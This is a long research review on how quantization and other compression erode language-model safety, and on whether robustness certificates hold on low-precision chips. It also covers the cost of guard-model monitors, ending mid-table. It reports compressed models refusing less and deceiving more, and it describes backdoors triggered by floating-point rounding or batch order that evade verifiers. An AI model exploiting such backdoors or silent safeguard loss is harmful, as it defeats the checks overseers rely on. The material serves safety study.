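| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
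| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine hidden dangers are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Two more of those 11 got worse on both quality and safety. None of the 22 GGUF versions at 4 bits or more was a hidden danger. Kadadekar also paired every quality measure with every safety measure. In all 36 pairs, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no single quality threshold could work for every model.

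A language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the answers, and Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of them as a check. No person checked either set of labels. The two models agreed on 89.9% of the labels overall, but on only 73.8% for truthfulness. Using the second set of labels did not change any of the nine classifications.

The size of the losses is less certain than the table suggests. The refusal column appears to come from a search for typical refusal phrases, because the maximum changes are smaller by Gemma's labels, at 57 points for AWQ, 51 for GPTQ and 8 for the 3-bit GGUF format. By those labels, the 3-bit Llama version would not have met the ten-point threshold. For one version of Mistral, the refusal rates from the phrase search and from Gemma differed by 65 points. The losses in AWQ and GPTQ are large by either measure.

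Kadadekar also looked for an easy-to-check warning sign. Measurements inside the models mostly failed. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's internal activity that largely controls refusal, but this direction was almost the same in every compressed version tested, including those that had stopped refusing. The wording of the refusals was more useful, because the dangerous versions began their refusals in more varied ways. An index of these changes flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and it cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. But Kadadekar fitted the index to these same versions, so it needs recalibrating before use elsewhere.

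The largest models in the study have about 7 billion parameters, and every test was a single exchange in English. Kadadekar leaves open whether models with 13 or 70 billion parameters would show the same pattern.

### Four-bit rounding against random changes

Any change to a model's weights might weaken its refusals if it is large enough. To find out whether quantization does something more specific, Kaya compared ordinary 4-bit versions of three models, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters, with artificial versions containing errors of the same size. If W stands for the original weights and E for the error that rounding adds, the artificial versions had weights

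$$W + aE$$

Setting a = 1 gives the ordinary 4-bit model, and setting a = −1 reverses the sign of every error. Kaya also shuffled the errors within each group of weights or replaced them with random noise.

Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts after quantization. In a different test, Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply, and Qwen2.5 3B continued with harmful content more often after quantization than before. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

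| Version | Llama 3.2 3B: change in compliance (points) | Qwen2.5 3B: change in harmful continuations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| Default 4-bit | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| 4-bit errors with signs reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Average of six random versions | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| AWQ | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Q4_K_M, a common GGUF format | +2.5 | −1.2 |

The averages near zero in the random versions suggest that changes in these models' compliance depend on the particular pattern of errors, not just on the models being disturbed. But six random versions is a small sample, and for Llama they ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so an arbitrary change can also have a noticeable effect.

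The Llama model did not become better at recognising harm. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Perplexity was a weak indicator of the change in behaviour. With half of the rounding error, Llama's perplexity rose by about 0.5%, but its compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

Kaya's study also shows why changes in single answers are poor evidence of a change in overall safety. In the supplied-opening test, 8-bit compression changed the label on 3–10% of answers, but the overall rates did not change significantly because the changes went both ways. For the 4-bit Llama model, 54 of 400 jailbreak prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went the other way, a net shift towards refusal of about 10 percentage points.

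### Compressing the key-value cache

Operators can also quantize the key-value cache, the working memory that grows as a model processes and generates text. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts in total. They left the weights at 16 bits, so any change came from the cache. Their main measure was the share of the original model's refusals that became compliance after quantization.

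The models began losing refusals at very different bit widths. Qwen2.5 7B broke down at 6 bits and lost 90% of its refusals at 4 bits. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% at 4 bits, although its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had no serious losses until 2 bits, when they lost 58% and 92% respectively.

Perplexity was misleading in both directions. Llama's perplexity rose to 31 at 3 bits, although the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Qwen's perplexity at 6 bits was 1,803 times its normal value, so nobody who checked it would have deployed that version. Mistral is therefore a better example of a hidden loss than Qwen, although its numbers are smaller.

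Operators also need to know which 8-bit format they are using. Xu and colleagues describe cache quantization as a production default in widely used serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang. When they ran Qwen2.5 7B in vLLM with an 8-bit floating-point cache, the model lost 30.3% of its refusals in one variant of the format and 7.1% in another. In a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit levels, it lost 0.2%. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to cover a wider range of values, leaving fewer for precision.

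A model compressed to 2 bits may no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5 9B complied with 55% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Its refusals of safe requests also rose from 2% to 85%, which a test using only harmful prompts would have missed.

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to the spread of values in the cache. A few positions in each list of numbers vary much more than the others, so if all positions share one set of levels, the gaps are too wide for the rest. Where refusal depends on the quieter positions, finer groups with their own levels restore it. Where it overlaps with the extreme positions, the operator may have to keep whole layers at 16 bits. These are some of their repairs:

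| Model | Cache bits | Refusals lost | After repair | Repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | Groups of 64 | about 3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% | Groups of 64 | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3 | 43.8% | 6.9% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% | Groups of 64 | about 3% |

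Choosing a repair takes about 35 minutes on a graphics chip, which at 1,000 watts uses roughly 0.6 kilowatt-hours, as much as 1,700 short chatbot answers. The operator needs to do this only once for each model. The repairs slow the model down by less than 1%, but the repaired Mistral still loses one refusal in fourteen, and the repair for Phi removes a large part of the memory saving.

### Bias, deception and truthfulness

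Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked for stereotyped answers instead of harmful ones. They used 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups, in which the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. The right choice is always "unknown". Three models answered every question five times at each of five precisions. The researchers then took the questions for which the 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotype, and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer after quantization:

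| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

This way of counting can only find new stereotypes. On questions where the model had always chosen the stereotype, its answers moved away from it at 3 bits. The overall effect was still harmful, as the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, while "unknown" answers fell from 76% to 63%. Rath and Maliakkal argue that the models lose some of their trained ability to withhold judgment and fall back on associations from their original training text.

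They also argue that standard quality measures miss the damage. This is plausible for Mistral at 4 bits, but the abstract overstates the case. It says perplexity rises by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but the measured increases are 2.8% to 10.5%. At 3 bits, where most of the new stereotypes appear, perplexity rises by at least 10%, which a careful developer would notice.

Compression can change some of a model's safety behaviours more than others. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that a basic 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, compared with 42.7% for the original. Accuracy on a truthfulness test barely changed, from 51.5% to 51.9%. The basic 4-bit version fulfilled 19.0% of unsafe requests and the original 14.7%, but a version compressed with AWQ fulfilled only 11.0%.

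Each test used 300 samples and was run only once, so much of this could be noise. If the two sets of answers are independent, the margin of error is about 8 points for the 11-point rise in deception and about 6 points for the 4-point rise in unsafe answers, so only the rise in deception is clearly more than chance.

### Why the studies disagree

Several studies found that compression did little harm to safety. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, compressed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five methods. The success rate of harmful English requests on their two main tests never rose by more than 3 points and sometimes fell, excluding one combination that produced only nonsense. Kaya reports that *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and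 Pal, 2026) similarly found little change at 4 bits, with more refusals in some models.

The number of bits explains part of the disagreement. Safety losses can be large at 2 or 3 bits and small at 8, and studies that average over formats can hide both. For example, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that 8-bit quantization preserved safety, whereas 4-bit weights tended to reduce it, by 10.5% for Llama 3.

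A model's size also affects its safety, but doesn't reliably predict it. In the same study, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model was 23.2% less safe than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so a developer who saves energy by choosing a smaller model may lose more safety than one who quantizes a larger model. In the cache experiments, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model was safe at 4 bits, unlike the 7-billion-parameter one. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 98% of its refusals at 2 bits, and in Rath and Maliakkal's tests, two models of about 7 billion parameters differed by a factor of three.

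The results that are hardest to reconcile are for Llama 3.2 3B, which Kadadekar and Kaya both tested. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered its refusal rate by more than 20 points. Kaya found that AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ made the model slightly less compliant. Neither model size nor the number of bits can explain this conflict. The two researchers used different software, prompts and ways of labelling answers, and AWQ and GPTQ also depend on the sample text that guides the rounding. If Kaya is right that the exact pattern of errors matters, two files compressed with the same method may well behave differently. The researchers agreed on Q4_K_M, which caused no significant change in Kaya's tests and a change of at most 3 points in Kadadekar's.

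Labelling can also create or hide an effect. Kaya labelled 800 of the replies by hand without knowing which version had written them. Qwen2.5 3B's increase in harmful continuations was 19.4 points by the hand labels, though with a margin of error of about 14 points, and 6.2 points by the automatic judge. Many replies were cut off by the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to count those as harmful.

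Automatic judges make the opposite mistake when a model has broken down, counting unusable answers as compliance with harmful requests. In the one combination that failed in Al Hakim and colleagues' study, the classifiers recorded a 100% success rate for harmful requests even though the answers were irrelevant or invalid. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B appeared to fulfil unsafe requests at a rate 21 percentage points higher than the original, but 42% of its answers were repetitive and incoherent.

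The loss of safety also depends on the language. Al Hakim and colleagues found that compressing Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ reduced its share of safe answers by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. Since most safety tests use English, they probably understate the losses for people who use other languages.

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, which adds more noise to safety tests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that for 18–28% of harmful prompts, the same model refused in some runs and complied in others, depending on the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Researchers who test each prompt only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of quantization.

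### Pruning and distillation

Pruning seems riskier than moderate quantization, though there is less evidence on pruning. Al Hakim and colleagues cite work by Hong and colleagues, which found that quantization was generally safer and that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness at 4 bits. Rath and Maliakkal describe how pruning can make a model produce less toxic text, perhaps only because it writes worse in general, but can also make it treat social groups less equally. Pruning that deletes the weights that matter least on average may remove information about minorities.

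Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) from a larger one (the teacher), so the teacher's test results don't apply to the student. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities, not just its final answers, may learn when to be uncertain and may invent fewer facts. But it can pick up the teacher's biases in the same way. Rath and Maliakkal note that nobody has explored what happens when the teacher is itself quantized.

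### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to use more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions changed a model's behaviour significantly, and Kaya recommends 8 bits wherever memory allows. However, the chip has to fetch about twice as much data for 8-bit weights as for 4-bit weights, which gives up part of the energy saving.

Al Hakim and colleagues keep only selected weights at 16 bits. They score each weight by how strongly it affects the model's loss on safety and fairness examples, minus its effect on ordinary text, and protect the highest-scoring weights. In their main experiments, they protected 60% of the weights and reduced the rest to 4 bits. This averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, almost three times as many as full 4-bit quantization. Protecting 40% still takes 8.8 bits, more than an ordinary 8-bit version, and the 8-bit methods in the same study were already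 more stable than the 4-bit ones. Protecting 20% takes 6.4 bits and looks more useful. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original, but its score on a multiple-choice safety test fell by about 2.7 points.

The repaired models also differ unexpectedly from the originals. Llama's share of safe answers in Korean was 15% originally, 10% after AWQ and 66% after the repair at the 60% setting. Preserving the original's weights can't by itself explain such a large rise over the original. The model may have become more cautious in general, but a test made up of harmful requests can't show whether it now refuses harmless ones too.

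Alignment-aware quantization takes safety into account when rounding a model's weights. Ordinary methods choose the rounded values that best preserve the model's general output. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) proposes adding a safety term to the optimisation objective, and *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantization with another round of safety training. *Q-resafe* (2025) instead repairs the safety of an already quantized model. These methods need extra computation only once for each compressed version and can keep the weights at low precision, so they should add little or no energy use per request. Rath and Maliakkal doubt that general safety repairs will fully prevent an increase in stereotyping, so developers would have to test for bias separately.

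Developers can also make the original model sturdier before anyone compresses it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short stage after ordinary safety training. At each step they change the weights θ by a small random amount βv, measure the loss f, do the same with the opposite change, and estimate the direction of improvement as

$$\frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v$$

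Because each step measures the model's behaviour under disturbance, the training favours weights whose safety survives small errors. A step takes two forward passes and no backward pass, so it needs about two-thirds of the computation of an ordinary training step. But the estimates are noisy, and training a model this way from the start would take far too many steps. Liu and colleagues therefore use the method only briefly, on the layers most sensitive to noise and quantization. The compressed model needs no extra energy per request, but the method requires the ability to retrain the original model.

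The compressed model still needs to be tested after any of these repairs, but the test takes little energy. Running 400 prompts through two versions of a small model, with up to 128 tokens per answer, generates at most about 100,000 tokens. At 1 joule per token, that takes 28 watt-hours, about as much as 80 short chatbot answers, so energy use is unlikely to be the reason if developers skip the test.

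### A test for frontier models

A developer of one of the largest models could settle most of this by comparing the versions it serves with their originals. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't have a closed model's weights or reliably know which formats it runs in. The developer would need to test the original, an 8-bit version, a version with compressed weights, one with a compressed cache and one with both, as well as several with random errors of the same size as those from compression. Because people can exploit quantization, testers should use the exact files that go into service.

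The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that resemble them, and questions that test for bias and deception, in several languages. Every version of the model should answer each prompt several times at the usual sampling settings. People who don't know which version produced an answer should label a sample of the answers, including some that the automatic judge labelled the same for both versions.

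The number of prompts depends on how often the labels differ. If two versions get different labels on a share c of n prompts, the margin of error for the net change is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}$$

In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5 3B, c was 18% and n was 562, which gives a margin of 3.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 6,900 prompts for each type of behaviour. At 0.34 Wh per answer, running them once would use 2.3 kilowatt-hours per version, or 23 for ten versions. Agents need a separate test, since a model that still refuses in conversation might be less careful during a long task. A thousand such tasks at 150 Wh each would use 150 kilowatt-hours per version. These amounts are tiny compared with the 340 megawatt-hours or so that a service uses each day to answer a billion messages.

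If the random errors weakened refusals as much as real quantization did, the developer would need more robust safety training. The method in *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) can help show what has gone wrong inside the model. It reads the model's internal activity just before the reply begins and counts the danger-related words the model is ready to produce. It then calculates how often a dangerous prompt gets a higher count than a harmless one with alarming wording. A result near 50% means the model no longer tells the two apart. If the result stays high while refusals fall, the model still recognises the danger but no longer acts on it.

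Testing one frontier model would not be enough, because the small models changed in opposite directions. If compressed versions of several frontier models stayed within 1 point of their originals in every kind of test, developers could reasonably treat those formats as safe for models of that size and check new versions with a shorter test. If the results varied from one compressed file to the next, as they did for Kaya, every new version would need the full comparison.

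## Whether a certificate still holds on low-power hardware

Most certificates describe a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the chip has to round them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding rarely matters unless someone has tampered with the weights. With fewer bits, the rounding errors grow, and a developer needs either a proof about the chip's arithmetic or a limit on how much the chip's output can differ from the exact network's. A certificate that covers running the chip at a lower voltage is harder to produce, because the resulting memory errors differ from chip to chip.

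### How rounding breaks a proof

The two-unit network from the explanation of bounds computes y = 1.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), and a positive y means "stop sign". The proof showed that y is at least 0.2 for every x between −2 and 2. Suppose a low-power chip stores each unit's output in 3 bits. The outputs lie between 0 and 3, so the eight available levels are 3/7, or about 0.43, apart. Here is the calculation for x = 1.9, near the edge of the certified range:

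| Value | Exact | Stored in 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1.9 | 1.71 |
| ReLU(x + 1) | 2.9 | 3.00 |
| y | 0.2 | −0.09 |

Because one value rounds down and the other rounds up, the network no longer recognises the stop sign. The proof is still correct for the exact network, but the chip runs the rounded one. With 8 bits, the levels would be 0.012 apart and each stored value would be wrong by at most 0.006, so y could not fall below 0.188. In general, the certificate still holds if the smallest value of y in the exact network is larger than the total error rounding can cause.

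Most networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds to a fixed number of significant digits, so large numbers have large errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time.

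### False certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these errors can produce false certificates for real networks. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 and certified images with an exact verifier. Then they looked for counterexamples in three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until the verifier can only just certify it.
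2. Ask the verifier for the permitted alteration that comes closest to changing the answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to that altered image, within the permitted limit, until the software that runs the network gives a different answer.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images and five ways of running the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which runs the network faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. Jia and Rinard warn that certifying a slightly larger disturbance than necessary does not guarantee protection, because someone who designs the network can make its rounding errors much larger.

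However, their method deliberately looks for images right at the point where the network's answer changes. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched ordinary test images at the usual disturbance sizes and found no false certificates for three normally trained 32-bit networks. False certificates appeared only with specially constructed inputs and disturbances with a total length of about 0.000002 or less, compared with the usual 0.14 to 0.3. In 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at lengths of up to 0.009, which is thousands of times larger but still well below the usual sizes.

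Murray then sabotaged the networks, in the digit classifier's case by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge numbers cause large rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a sabotaged CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

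Szász and colleagues hid backdoors that the hardware can trigger. One of their networks has 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed this kind of backdoor. Another backdoor depends on the order of additions. On one graphics chip, the network with this backdoor misclassified almost every image when it processed them one at a time, but worked normally in batches of ten. The verifiers detected this backdoor but all missed a harder version, which none of the tested machines triggered. An operator might change the batch size to save energy without regarding it as a change to the model.

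These attacks require control over the weights, so they matter most to people who download models from untrusted sources. For ordinary models, changing the chip may have little effect. *ProCerDCL* (2026) tests models statistically after they have been optimised for a particular chip. With NVIDIA's TensorRT software, the certified disturbance sizes were identical on two generations of graphics chips for all 200 inputs. But those certificates cover randomly chosen disturbances, and an attacker would look for the worst one.

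### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's solution is to add the rounding error to the condition for a certificate. If L limits how quickly the top answer's lead can shrink and ε is the permitted disturbance, the certifier requires

$$\text{lead} > L \times \varepsilon + E$$

where E limits the effect of rounding on every input within ε, not just on the original one. The developer can reduce E by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring some of the actual errors. This table gives the share of test images that each network classifies correctly and with a certificate:

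| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

Each certificate takes at most 16 milliseconds on a laptop, so allowing for rounding needs very little energy. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, the method certifies nothing, because E becomes too large. Many chips multiply in 16 bits but add up the results in 32, which reduces the error. Murray has not yet extended the analysis to such chips.

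Most other verifiers ignore rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among those that assume exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers say in the 2025 competition report that it does account for floating-point errors. Kaulen and colleagues checked claimed counterexamples by running the network in real software, but there is no equally simple way to check a claimed proof.

Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its rounding, but this is much harder. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tool CBMC correctly solved 371 of 912 problems but gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in the same setting, but solved only 162 problems.

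### Verifying a quantized network bit by bit

Quantizing a network invalidates its old certificate, but a new certificate for the quantized network can be more reliable. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. A network that uses only integers can therefore give the same answer on every chip, and a verifier can model the chip's exact behavior. For this reason, Jia and Rinard suggest quantization as a remedy.

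Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe each unit of such a network as

$$y = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(2^N - 1,\ \left\lfloor \frac{\sum_j w_j x_j + b}{2^k} \right\rfloor\right)\right)$$

The unit multiplies its inputs x by the weights w, adds a constant b, divides by 2^k, rounds down, and keeps the result between 0 and the largest number that N bits can hold. If k is 4, for example, the unit divides by 16, so every total from 96 to 111 gives 6, and 112 gives 7.

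This rounding turns the output of an 8-bit unit into 256 flat steps, whereas an ordinary ReLU unit has two straight pieces, so methods that rely on straight lines work poorly. Henzinger and colleagues instead worked out which values each unit could take, then translated the network into logical conditions on individual bits. They tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. Their method solved every problem at the smallest disturbance and 56% at four times that size. The best earlier setup solved 93% and 1%, respectively.

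They also proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers generally believe that some of these problems are harder than the NP-complete ones, which include verifying an exact ReLU network. The proof encodes logical statements that alternate between "for every" and "there exists", using numbers long enough to hold entire truth tables.

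The result that quantization can make verification harder has little bearing on an ordinary 8-bit chip. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that the extra difficulty arises only when the property to prove refers to individual bits and the length of the numbers is part of the problem. A few characters can specify a length of 1,000,000 bits, but the verifier then has to handle numbers that long. If the network is already quantized, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for exact arithmetic.

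Even so, verifying quantized networks is difficult in practice, partly because real software quantizes in more complicated ways than the formula above. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models the scheme in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The paper's tool first searches for a counterexample, then tries quick bounds, and uses an exact integer solver only if both fail. It handled networks more than twice as large as earlier methods could, and ran up to 100 times faster than the exact solver alone.

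### Errors from low voltage

Running a chip below its safe voltage saves energy but makes its memory return some wrong bits, and these errors are less predictable than rounding. The error rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Suppose a chip stores weights between −1 and 1 as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so that 160 represents a weight of 0.25. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by less than 0.01, but flipping the highest bit turns 160 into 32, which represents a weight of −0.75.

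In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), Stutz and colleagues combine three ways of making a network tolerate such errors. They choose a number format in which errors do less harm, keep the weights within a narrow range, and flip random bits during training so that the network learns to work despite the flips. On CIFAR-10, this saved about 20% of the energy with 8-bit weights, and test error rose by less than one percentage point. With 4-bit weights and 1% of bits wrong, it saved about 30%, and test error rose by less than 2.5 points. If the savings come entirely from lower voltage, and energy falls with the square of the voltage, the voltages were about 11% and 16% lower.

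At a 1% bit error rate, about 4% of 4-bit weights contain at least one wrong bit. In a network with a million weights, around 39,000 are altered, so a certificate for the intended network doesn't apply to the one on the chip. Stutz and colleagues' results are also averages over test images, and a network can keep its average accuracy while becoming easier to attack.

Because the pattern of errors can stay fixed for a given chip and voltage, a developer could in principle read back the faulty weights and certify those. But each chip would need its own certificate, and a new one if the voltage changed. Training on one chip's errors is similarly limited. The extended study, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), found that networks trained on a measured error pattern did not generalize to other voltages or to patterns from other memory. Training with random errors avoids this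 problem but still doesn't provide a proof.

The chip can keep the original certificate valid by storing extra bits that reveal errors, or by raising the voltage whenever it reads important data. Both methods use more energy or space, so the developer gives up part of the saving.

### A chip that used less energy with its defences on

Neuromorphic chips save energy because their units communicate through short pulses, called spikes, and use power mostly when a spike arrives. A defence that reduces the number of spikes could therefore save energy as well as stop attacks.

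Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, tested this on the Akida AKD1000, a commercial chip from BrainChip. The network looked for faults in sensor data from a simulated lunar rover. One type of attack followed the network's gradients to make a fault look normal, and the other shifted spikes by up to 3 milliseconds. Kaczmarek added three defences one after another:

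- The input layer represents each signal as a set of probabilities over possible spike patterns, so a small shift in timing changes little.
- Each unit becomes temporarily harder to activate after it fires, which suppresses sudden bursts.
- Connections whose strength has been fluctuating learn more slowly. (The network continues to learn while it runs.)

| Defences in use | Gradient attacks that succeed | Timing attacks that succeed | Energy per inference (microjoules) |
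|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 |
| Input encoding | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 |
| Input encoding and adaptive units | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 |
| All three | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 |

The input encoding increased energy use by 6.6% because it produced more spikes. With all three defences, the chip used 6.4% less energy than with none, and accuracy on ordinary data did not fall. Ten repeated runs varied by 1 or 2 microjoules, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Each inference uses very little energy, and one short chatbot answer uses as much as 25 million of them.

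But the measurement covers only the chip's board. Part of the input encoding runs on an ordinary computer connected to the board, and when the encoding was the only defence, the time spent outside the chip rose by 0.08 milliseconds. If the computer drew even one extra watt during that time, it would use 80 microjoules, far more than the 3 microjoules saved on the chip. The results for the full set of defences show no such increase, even though that set includes the same encoding, and Kaczmarek does not explain why.

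This is also a single study of one chip and one task, using a defence framework that Kaczmarek developed. Kaczmarek expects similar savings on other event-driven chips but has not tested them, and notes that an ordinary graphics chip would probably save little because it does the full calculation anyway. The attack results are also not a certificate. When Kaczmarek made the gradient attack 50% stronger, its success rate against the full defence rose from 18.7% to 35.4%.

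### What aviation authorities ask for

A developer seeking approval for an aircraft system has to provide evidence about the model on the device. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. The developer has to identify each conversion or optimisation between the two, such as quantization, and show that it has not harmed the properties established for the trained model. The developer also has to consider differences between the training computer and the onboard one, and test the final version within the device's limits on power and response time.

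Calculating how far apart the two versions' outputs can be can provide part of this evidence. If no score can differ by more than e, the quantized network must choose the same answer whenever the original's top score leads by more than 2e. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) calculates such limits for ten of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Its more precise method took about 0.4 seconds per case on an Apple M5 processor, so energy is no obstacle.

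The limits are useful only for small ranges of inputs. When each input could move by 0.012 in either direction, the calculated range of differences was 1.4 wide on average, but at 0.102 it was 706 wide. Much of that width comes from the method rather than from quantization, because the method follows the two networks separately, as if they could receive different inputs from the same range. At 0.074, the results for 6, 8 and 10 bits differed by less than 0.3%, which suggests that rounding contributed very little. Debbas and colleagues report only the width of the limits, not whether the networks would give a pilot the same advice.

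Fixed limits on power and time exclude some defences that would work in a data centre. Randomized smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies takes about 1,000 times the energy of a single answer. The limits also apply to the worst case. Kaczmarek's chip took 1.2 milliseconds on average, well within the study's 5-millisecond limit for real-time control, but an assessor would need to know the longest time and highest power that any input could cause. On an event-driven chip, time and power may both rise when an unusual input sets off many spikes.

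EASA's guidance so far covers models that stop learning before approval. Kaczmarek's network keeps changing its connections while it runs, so evidence about the approved version would gradually stop applying. A developer could switch the learning off, but the largest drop in energy use came with the defence that controls learning, and Kaczmarek did not test a network with fixed connections.

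## How cheaply a running model can be monitored

A monitor checks the model in use, at whatever precision and on whatever chip it runs, so its findings don't depend on tests of an earlier version. But it uses energy as long as the model runs. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic cut the overhead of its monitors for weapons-related requests from 23.7% to probably less than 1%. OpenAI's newer monitoring of agents has an overhead of about 20%, mainly because it looks for a wider range of problems in much longer records.

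### Guard models, cascades and probes

The simplest monitor is a guard model, a separate language model that reads the request and the reply and scores how likely they are to be harmful. If it reads everything that the main model reads and writes, its overhead in operations is the ratio of their sizes:

$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{N_{\text{guard}}}{N_{\text{main}}}$$

A guard model with 4 billion parameters adds about 15% to the compute needed to run a main model with 27 billion. The same guard would add only 8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, provided it could still judge the stronger model's output well enough.

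For Anthropic's cascade of two guards, the formula c₁ + p × c₂ gave 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second guard on everything. The first stage uses 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving the first stage's compute would therefore save more, reducing the total from 0.43 to 0.27, while halving the second stage's would reduce it only to 0.38.

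With a probe, the first stage takes almost no compute. The comparison below uses a main model with 27 billion parameters and a guard with 4 billion. The 5.5% is the share of real traffic that Anthropic's probe passed on to the second stage.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on everything | 8 billion | 15% |
| Small guard, then the full guard for 10% | 3.5 billion | 6.4% |
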